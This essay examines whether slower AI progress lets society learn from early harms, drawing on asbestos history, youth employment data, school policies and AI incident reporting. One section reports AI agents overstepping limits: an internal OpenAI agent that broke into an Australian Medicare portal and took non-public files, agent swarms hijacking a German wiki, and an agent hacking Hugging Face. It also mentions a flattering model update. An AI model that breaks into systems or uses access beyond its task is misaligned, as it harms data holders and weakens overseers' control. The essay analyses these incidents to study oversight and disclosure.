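# Societal adaptation time and the chance to learn from early AI harms

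## The claim that slower AI progress gives society time to learn

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means the changes that people, companies and governments make outside AI systems so that those systems do less harm. For example, a bank might start phoning customers before it releases a large transfer, a school might rewrite its exam rules, or a parliament might pass a law against a new kind of fraud. Such changes often take years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Much of the argument over how fast AI should develop is about this mismatch.

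The claim is that slower growth in AI capabilities would make societies safer, even if engineers found no better way to build the systems in the meantime. With more time between generations of systems, people would encounter each generation's harms while they were still small. They could then form habits, change laws and act on warnings before a later generation made much worse damage possible. Some heads of AI companies now make this argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that developers may have to slow down so that society can "harden" around new capability levels, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows without stopping it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

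Economic history makes the idea somewhat plausible. Farming and mining employed more than 14 per cent of British workers in 1920 and almost 1 per cent by 2016. When trades shrink that gradually, older workers retire and younger people find other work. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) contrasts this with the "China shock", the sudden Chinese competition that hit American textile workers, many of whom lived in the same few places and could not adjust fast enough. But learning from AI harms requires more than adapting to job losses does, because mill closures are easy to notice and cheap textiles do not become a thousand times more dangerous within a few years.

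### From a small harm to a change in force

For an early harm to protect anyone later, five things have to happen in order: a small harm occurs, someone notices it, the people who could act on it accept what caused it, norms or rules change, and the change takes effect before a much larger harm of the same kind is possible.

Society may fail to learn from an AI harm because nobody reports it, its cause is unclear, or people are slow to act on it. For example, a bookkeeper might pay a false invoice because an AI model wrote an email asking for the money in the exact style of the company's director. The company may not report the fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence on AI risks with over 100 experts, found that firms and individuals often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment, and that reliable figures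 on its frequency are lacking. If the company does report its loss, it may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. Even when the cause is known, action can take a long time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that societies took decades to act against smoking after knowledge of its effects had become common.

Extra time helps only with the steps in learning from a harm that people would otherwise lack time to complete. If a company hides a loss caused by AI, others won't learn from it even with ten more years. The claim therefore assumes that people would complete every step if they had longer, which its supporters do not always say.

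### Capability, deployment, diffusion and adaptation

"Progress" in AI covers several things that can move at different speeds. The scam email separates them fairly well.

A *capability* is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer has access to it. A model that can imitate the director's writing has that capability even before its developer releases it. Models can already write text that people mistake for a human's. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had conversed for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did so 77 per cent of the time.

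*Deployment* means putting a system to use, either inside the company that built it or with the public. If the developer gives the model to its own sales staff six months before customers get it, deployment has begun even though no scammer has used it yet.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to more users, firms and countries. The first developer has only limited influence over it, because repeating an achievement keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A scammer can cheaply remove the safeguards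 from a downloaded copy.

Bernardi and colleagues use *adaptation* to mean reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for scams, fewer people lose money, but society has not adapted, because a scammer with a different model can still deceive an unprepared bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper's company starts to require a second signature on large payments, it has adapted, and the requirement also works against scammers who don't use AI. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

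### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a path with five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Measures at the first two stages change the capability or who can get it, while adaptation covers the other three. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a scam email to one recipient. The criminal uses a model to write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, breaks into the company's systems and sells what he finds to a foreign state.

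Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt. For example, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find. Criminal penalties also count as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the fact, because they mainly deter attempts. Defence lowers the chance that the emails succeed once they are sent. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a successful break-in. The manufacturer might have planted misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot rely on the stolen files. For an ordinary victim of fraud, the remedy is more likely to be insurance or compensation, an example from *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language version of the framework.

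Societies have to adapt by repeating a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the chosen ones and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going *resilience*, and they see the pace of AI as a particular strain on it. Institutions need money, technical staff and ways of settling collective-action problems, and new problems may arrive faster than they can deal with the old ones. The strain is worst where even a temporary delay makes the damage permanent. Mass job losses, for instance, might cause political instability that is much harder to repair than the first stages of automation would have been. They therefore recommend, among other measures, staged release, in which a company opens a system to gradually larger groups so that society has longer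 to respond.

The framework sorts measures by type, but Bernardi and colleagues do not vouch for the particular ones they list. Their historical evidence that adaptation works is real, but it comes from less dangerous cases. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped bring road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. By then people had been driving for well over half a century. Many died because the response was slow, but the worst possible car crash had stayed about as severe throughout, so society as a whole was never at risk. For AI, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work. In one case where they could give figures, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised viewers' accuracy in identifying them from only 10.7 to 21.6 per cent.

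### Why fast progress weakens several safeguards at once

Safeguards protect best in layers. If a fraudulent email gets past the spam filter, the bookkeeper may still spot it, and if she pays by mistake, the bank may still recover the money. This protection depends on the layers failing independently.

In a hypothetical example, public understanding, law and industry practice each fail against some danger one year in ten. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together one year in a thousand. The result changes if the failures share a cause, such as the speed of AI progress. If AI improves slowly in four years out of five, every safeguard holds in those years. In the fifth, AI improves rapidly and each safeguard independently has an even chance of failing. Each still fails one year in ten on average, but all three fail together one year in forty, which is twenty-five times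 as often. Someone who judges each safeguard alone, and finds its failure rate tolerable, could therefore badly underestimate the overall risk.

The pace of AI looks like a common cause of this kind. Many people learned to recognise scam emails by their clumsy language, but a fluent model removes that clue. Law is slow by design. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve significantly from month to month, so the technology can change before a rule is in force. For example, some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since learned to raise capability by using more computation when the model answers, which a training threshold can miss. Haste also weakens industry practice, because a company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Tests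 also become outdated. In one study, deepfake detectors performed about 50 per cent worse on fakes from the real world than on the older collections that researchers normally use to evaluate them.

A handful of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in all three fields at once. Slower progress would not remove that dependence, but it would give people more time to find the flaw before they built more applications on the model.

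However, the same capability that improves scams can also improve spam filters, and Bengio and colleagues regard the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. If defenders get new models first, a sudden jump may strengthen one safeguard in the same year that it weakens the others, so the real correlation could be much lower than in the invented example.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this timing problem long before present-day AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) links his best-known sentence, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen,"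 to the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind technology.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) think readers have neglected most of Collingridge's explanations for the second half of the dilemma. He argued that technologies become entrenched, that competition between firms or nations narrows the options anyone considers, and that experts with a stake in a technology dismiss criticism of it. He also argued that large systems with long lead times and high capital costs are the slowest to correct. He favoured technologies in which mistakes do little damage and people can find and fix them quickly.

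Societies have often brought a technology under control after it spread, although the dilemma, read strictly, leaves no good moment to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes a common pattern in which control lags behind and then catches up. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Control caught up most smoothly where the mechanism of harm was already familiar. It was slower and more contentious where scientists had discovered a new mechanism, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and for loosely defined technologies, among which the article includes AI. The pattern also succeeds only if the environment can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

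Scam emails are an easy case by this standard. Fraud is old, and banks, courts and police can recognize it even when a machine wrote the email. An AI system that caused harm by pursuing goals its operators never gave it would be much less familiar, and people would probably take longer to agree on what had happened.

The claim about slower AI adds to Collingridge's argument by focusing on the period between his two extremes, when harms have become visible and people can still do something about them. The length of that period depends partly on the pace of progress, which people can influence. But systems also become entrenched through use. If capability grows slowly while millions of firms build today's systems into their daily work, society gains time to act even as those systems become harder to change.

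### The adaptation window and the three speeds

The *adaptation window* is the time between the first visible harm of some kind and the point when that kind of harm could be catastrophic. For the scam email, it runs from when bookkeepers start losing money to when the same skill at deception could, say, get attackers into the control rooms of many power stations at once. *Institutional lag* is the time from recognising a harm to having a rule or practice in force against it. A society learns in time if it notices the harm, accepts its cause and gets through the institutional lag before the window closes.

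Suppose those steps take six years and the window is four. Halving the pace of capability progress lengthens the window to eight years, so the new rule is in place two years before the window closes. If the steps take twenty years, the same slowdown leaves society twelve years short, although some partial measures may be working by then. If they take two, society would have adapted in time without a slowdown. On this simple picture, a slowdown helps most when the window is somewhat shorter than the time society needs. It doesn't help with a kind of harm that has no small version, because then there is no window to lengthen.

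Whether society has time to learn from early AI harms depends on three speeds. The speed of capability progress largely determines when the chance to learn ends, and the speed of institutions determines how long the response takes. The speed of deployment affects when the first harms appear and how many people experience them, and it can differ sharply from the speed of capability progress. In a presentation for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put the share of American adults using generative AI at 40 per cent but its share of working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, and argued that adoption happens at human speed.

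Proposals for pacing AI progress act directly on capability, but they may also slow deployment, since people cannot use systems that do not exist yet. In that case the first harms would also come later, and the period in which society can learn from them may start later without lasting any longer.

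## How a harm is noticed and its cause accepted

A society begins to learn from a harm when somebody records an injury. Somebody else then has to collect enough records to compare, notice more cases than usual, and rule out other possible causes. These steps have taken anywhere from months to most of a century.

American doctors and officials were unusually quick to detect and act on the harm from RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Doctors began giving it in autumn 1998, and by July 1999 they had reported 15 cases of intussusception in vaccinated babies to a national system for suspected vaccine injuries. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. Some babies get it without any vaccine, so 15 cases alone were weak evidence that the vaccine was the cause. But most had begun within a week of a dose,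 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could estimate how many doses doctors had given and how many cases to expect without the vaccine. It told doctors to suspend vaccination that month. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, and later studies put the extra risk at roughly one in 10,000.

With AI, people may get stuck at any of these steps. If the bookkeeper who paid a false invoice reports it, her report may go to the police, a bank or an insurer, who don't routinely see each other's files. Even a complete count of such frauds would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people use the model and how many frauds would have happened anyway. To rule out other causes, researchers usually need a comparison with people who haven't encountered the technology, and few such people remain once most of a country uses it.

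### How much use it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose an AI system causes a certain injury once in every million user-years, where a user-year is one person using the system for one year. If the injuries are independent, the probability of at least one after a total *exposure* of *E* million user-years is 1 − e^(−*E*). This reaches 95 per cent when *E* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so it takes about three million user-years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm at all. Suppose also that people need two years to respond once they have seen it.

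| | One million users | One billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 95% chance of at least one case | 3 years | about 1 day |
| Expected cases by then | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cases during a two-year response | 2 | 2,000 |

With wide use, people notice the harm about a thousand times sooner, and no more injuries occur before they do. The extra injuries come afterwards, because the response takes two years however quickly the harm is noticed. With a billion users, people would have to respond in less than 18 hours to keep the later injuries down to two.

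This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that somebody recognises that the system caused the first injury. If victims report only one injury in ten, the exposure needed rises to 30 million user-years. It rises much further if the same injury also has causes unrelated to AI. If those causes injure 100 people in every million each year, the system raises the rate from 100 to 101. An analyst who wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting that increase, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, needs about 1.1 billion user-years. A million users would take more than a thousand years to supply that much exposure, while a billion would supply it in 13 months, during which the system would injure about 1,100 of them.

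Even that assumes that the background rate is steady and the analyst knows it exactly. If a recession or a change in record-keeping shifts the rate by 1 per cent, that shift is as large as the effect. Adding users will not separate the two, so the analyst needs a comparison group.

Having more users doesn't make a delayed harm visible sooner. Suppose each year of use carries a one-in-a-million risk of an injury that appears only ten years later. Nobody sees a case in the first ten years, whether the system has a million users or a billion. By then the million users have about ten hidden injuries among them, and the billion users about 10,000. Unless researchers find the danger some other way, for example in a laboratory, society can learn in time only if the adaptation window is longer than ten years.

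### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Lung disease caused by asbestos appears long after exposure, and lung disease from other causes was common. In their history of asbestos in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency collection of case studies, David Gee and Morris Greenberg date the first official warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Soon afterwards, a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man who said that the other nine people from his workroom had already died. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but he expected fewer like it because factories had begun to control their dust. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths at an asbestos textile mill.

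British officials considered the danger of asbestos dust in factories in 1911 and again in 1917, and both times decided the evidence didn't justify further action. They had only scattered reports, with no count of how many workers were ill. Tuberculosis was common and could explain a cough, and workers who became too ill left the factory, so inspectors saw mostly the healthier ones. No one surveyed the workers systematically until the end of the 1920s, when government medical inspector Edward Merewether found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about two-thirds of long-serving workers. Rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but they didn't protect the many people who handled asbestos elsewhere, such as builders.

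The process then started again with cancer. Doctors reported lung cancers in asbestos workers from the 1930s, and the epidemiologist Richard Doll established the raised risk in 1955. Around 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that typically appears decades after a person breathes in the dust. Some of the patients had lived near the mines but had never worked with asbestos. In 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, Britain banned the last kind of asbestos still in use. The Agency cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

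The Agency picked hazards that had turned out to be real, so its cases can't show how often early warnings are right. In the second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that regulators had acted against something harmless in only four. That is some reassurance about regulation, but their list would have left out warnings that proved wrong and that nobody had acted on.

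The history of asbestos suggests that time alone is not enough for a harm to be recognized. About thirty years passed between Deane's report and Merewether's survey, and for most of that time British officials had nobody counting cases. A survey like Merewether's needed no new science and could probably have been done a decade or two earlier.

AI harms will differ in how hard they are to notice and trace to a cause. Some are acute and traceable, such as a break-in that leaves logs. Others show up only as a difference between large groups, so no single victim can identify the cause. The hardest to notice would be slow, diffuse changes that reach nearly everybody and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

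### Acute harms: the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it took both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

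This should have been easy to notice, since the agent's developer had records of what it did, but the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on the ninth day after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian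 prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of such a delay. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. If a duty like California's had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's deadline would have brought that forward to 15 August, but neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

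The American laws would probably not have helped Australia. Developers report to state authorities, which have no duty to warn a foreign government, and California's definition covers a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that searches its own logs more carefully has more to report. A careless company may therefore look safer than a careful one unless the law also requires companies to search.

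Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is hiding an incident or doesn't know about it. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. By contrast, when another OpenAI agent broke into the technology firm Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A legal penalty for silence might have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident sooner, but only better monitoring could have helped it notice the July attack sooner.

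### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI harms so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies mainly on press reports that people submit and editors sort into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for them.

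A developer planning a customer-service chatbot can use the databases to look up how earlier ones failed, and a regulator can check whether a supposedly hypothetical danger has already occurred. A single well-documented case is enough for either purpose. But the totals don't measure risk. One entry may concern one person or millions. If the number of entries doubles in a year when AI use triples, the harm per user-year may well have fallen, or journalists may have lost interest, or they may have started to cover a kind of failure they used to ignore. The databases contain no figure for exposure, so the user cannot tell which. They also omit incidents that companies keep to themselves, and the German wiki would have been missing until Reuters found it.

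Aviation has a better source. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff about things that nearly went wrong. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentionally breaking a rule if the person reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw. These reports can't be used to calculate a reliable rate either, but they include many events that did no damage and would never have made the news.

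### Statistical harms: young people's jobs

When a young graduate can't find work, there is no specific incident to report, and the graduate rarely learns whether an employer wasn't hiring because it had bought an AI system or because it had a bad year. If AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people, only comparisons between large groups can reveal it. Researchers in three countries have made such comparisons, with conflicting results.

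The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the paper found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, since dismissals and resignations had not risen much.

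The gap remained when technology firms and computing jobs were excluded, and after adjustments for rising interest rates and remote work. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes remote work as another possible reason for employers to avoid beginners. The gap is widest where people use AI to replace tasks, which interest rates alone would not explain. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

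The gap also shrinks after adjusting for education, but this is harder to interpret. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at the book knowledge that a degree supplies, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. More payroll data of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right. The paper's own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), calls the results descriptive and says more can be expected from the accumulated evidence than from any one study.

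*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

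Statistics Canada found less to worry about. Employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI, according to *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, though workers in both groups left or lost jobs at similar rates. The Bank measured this change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can hardly account for all of it.

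These findings conflict less than the headlines do. None of the researchers found a collapse in total employment, and where they found a difference, it was mostly in hiring. They disagree about the cause. It seems likely that entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has changed in America and France, and fairly likely that AI is part of the reason, but a government that wanted proof before it acted would still be waiting after three and a half years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) gives two reasons why studies cannot yet determine the total effect: too little time has passed, and firms' use of AI remains modest. A slowdown in AI progress would give researchers more time, but it could also keep firms' use of AI modest for longer.

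### Statistical harms: learning at school

Schools should be easier to study, because researchers can give AI to one class and withhold it from another, but few have done so. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a review from Stanford University, identified 52 papers that could test cause and effect. The review drew on a collection of 1,686 papers, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), so about 97 per cent of them could not show whether AI had helped or harmed learning.

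Many of the early experiments were also too short. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review from a few months earlier, found only 20 causal papers among more than 800, and none of high quality on pupils in American schools. Much of the research concerned adults, or consisted of a single session of perhaps 20 minutes. AI clearly improved students' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed when they worked alone. This difference can delay the discovery of a harm for years. If a pupil uses AI for every essay, her marks may rise while her own writing gets worse, and her teacher may not find out until an exam where AI isn't allowed.

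Pooling the evidence can make matters worse if the studies are bad. Thirty-nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, all reported substantial benefits from AI in education. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 14 of them by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, who found serious flaws in all 14. One underlying study compared nursing students who had three hours of AI-assisted teaching a week with students who had no sessions at all. Others cited papers on generative AI that supposedly appeared before the technology was public. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on the subject had specifically invited work on AI's benefits, which discourages anyone with a disappointing result from submitting it. Other researchers had cited the 14 papers more than 3,000 times. A journal retracted one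 of the meta-analyses almost a year after publication.

Good evidence can accumulate quickly once researchers look for it. The number of causal papers in the Stanford reviews rose from 20 to 52 between the March and November editions. Deming (2026) reports in *The education of an AI skeptic* that he could find only a handful of high-quality studies in January, and they suggested that unrestricted use of AI harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomised trials, and had become somewhat more optimistic about particular uses. This evidence accumulated faster than the evidence on asbestos did. But a trial takes time to run and publish, so its results may describe a model that students no longer use, and no trial can yet follow a child who has had AI throughout school.

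### Slow and diffuse harms: gradual disempowerment

Some of the harms people fear from AI might have no identifiable victim, start date or control group. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a political idea spreads only if people pass it on. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

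Votes and consumer spending would still exist, but the authors expect them to lose influence as well. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to please its citizens, and one with automated police does not have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws make it easier to do without workers. Each step may be legal and useful to whoever takes it. A firm that refused to automate would lose business to one that automated, so a manager who saw the danger might automate anyway.

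Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends, because people would then have capable advisers acting in their interests. A voter could ask whether a tax reform would reduce her influence ten years later, and get an honest answer. Kulveit responded to objections like this in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He wrote that people who worry about lost jobs tend to assume that the state will share out the wealth, and that when discussion turns to the state, they rely on something else, such as culture, to keep it accountable. He argues that these safeguards all weaken together.

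Oil states provide some rough evidence. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less answerable to their citizens, as Kulveit's argument would predict, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even when a government needs its people's taxes less. The comparison covers only part of the argument, because no government has yet been able to do without its people's labour as well.

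Greenblatt's advisers would help people notice a harm, provided that people asked them and believed the answers. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers. But trade, taxes and the strength of unions also affect that share, and researchers have no world without AI to compare it with. If the share fell by five points over ten years, economists would probably argue about the cause for another ten, as they have about earlier falls. By then, on Kulveit's account, workers who wanted a response would have less power to demand one.

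## From a recognised harm to norms and laws

Once people accept what caused a harm, companies can change their products, users can change what they consider acceptable, and legislatures can pass laws. Companies have usually acted first, sometimes within days. Informal norms have taken years to settle, and most AI laws have taken one to seven years to come into force.

### Changes of practice by companies

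A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people excessively, and began to withdraw it three days later. No law required the withdrawal, but users had complained and the fix cost the company little.

Companies have been slower when a fix would lose them customers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The company announced new safety features the same day, but let minors keep having open-ended conversations with its characters for another thirteen months. Parental controls lose a company far fewer users than shutting minors out does, and OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT in September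 2025, about five weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died that April, sued it.

Such changes also apply only to the company that makes them, and it can drop them later. Competitors need not copy them, and the changes don't affect anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

### Norms in schools

Schools reacted to ChatGPT nearly as fast as a company could have. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles blocked the chatbot in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City followed in January. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. In September 2026, both cities restricted AI again. New York barred pupils up to eighth grade, who are mostly 14 or younger, from using generative AI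 in class, and limited older pupils to approved tools. Los Angeles blocked generative AI for a year on the devices it gives to students.

In the years between, most American teachers had to work out the rules for themselves. In 2023–24, only 18 per cent of principals told the research organisation RAND that their school or district had provided any guidance on AI. By spring 2025, 53 per cent of English, maths and science teachers were using AI to plan or teach lessons, up more than 25 percentage points in a year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). When Gallup asked teachers in early 2026 about ten tasks they might use AI for, about a third had no guidance and about half had only informal guidance.

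Parents had organised, and good studies of AI in schools were still scarce, so better evidence doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the new restrictions. In March 2026 New York proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that after a backlash the chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and more than half the city council signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. The Los Angeles decision surprised even the district's school board, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

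Only some of this looks like learning. The cities went from a ban to a welcome and back to a ban in 45 months, and both now have a year to decide on a permanent policy. But the second round of restrictions may last longer than the first, because some parents and teachers would now fight a reversal. Neither city's rule can do much about pupils who use chatbots for homework on their own phones.

### Norms on disclosure and companionship

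Academic publishers also wrote rules quickly. Within two months of ChatGPT's release, several leading journals had said that an AI system could not be an author and that researchers must declare its use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70 per cent had an AI policy by January 2025. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure. But when they searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI for writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI writing for each one that disclosed it.

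AI-written text also spread as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Some of the policies may have been too new to have much effect. Still, about two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, close to those journals' share of the total, so the policies had apparently done little to make authors more open.

Computer scientists disclose far more. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements on AI use in 40 per cent of the papers accepted at one large conference in 2025 and 64 per cent of those submitted to another for 2026. A likely reason is that the 2025 organisers had authors fill in a checklist with a question about AI assistants, and the 2026 organisers threatened to reject papers that concealed AI use.

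However, the norm that has developed is for authors to disclose mostly that AI polished their prose or edited their code, which is the least informative kind of disclosure. In a survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, 109 researchers thought disclosure mattered most when AI had helped to design the research or had done most of the work. The main professional societies have made only minor changes to their policies since early 2023, although AI tools have changed a great deal in that time.

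Embarrassment is part of the problem. People interviewed for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) decided whether to admit using AI based on the audience and the stakes. Some who were proud of the result still didn't say how they had produced it.

Norms about companion chatbots are even less settled. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes a "normative vacuum" in which users don't know, for example, whether a person with a human partner may also have an AI one. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), participants felt that AI romance was becoming more visible while most people around them still looked down on it. This disapproval might protect some people from unhealthy attachments, but it also gives those already attached a reason to hide their attachment, which makes any harm harder to notice.

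Using chatbots may itself shift these norms within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. After five days, they thought it more acceptable than before to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and to tell them intimate things. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the change may partly reflect being asked the same questions twice. If use did cause the change, wider use would help a norm form sooner, but people would come to accept the practice before anybody knew whether it was safe.

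### How long AI laws have taken

Laws take longer, but they bind companies that would rather not change. The counts below start when a bill was proposed if legislators acted before the harm, and from the first public reports if the harm came first.

| Rule | Count starts | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
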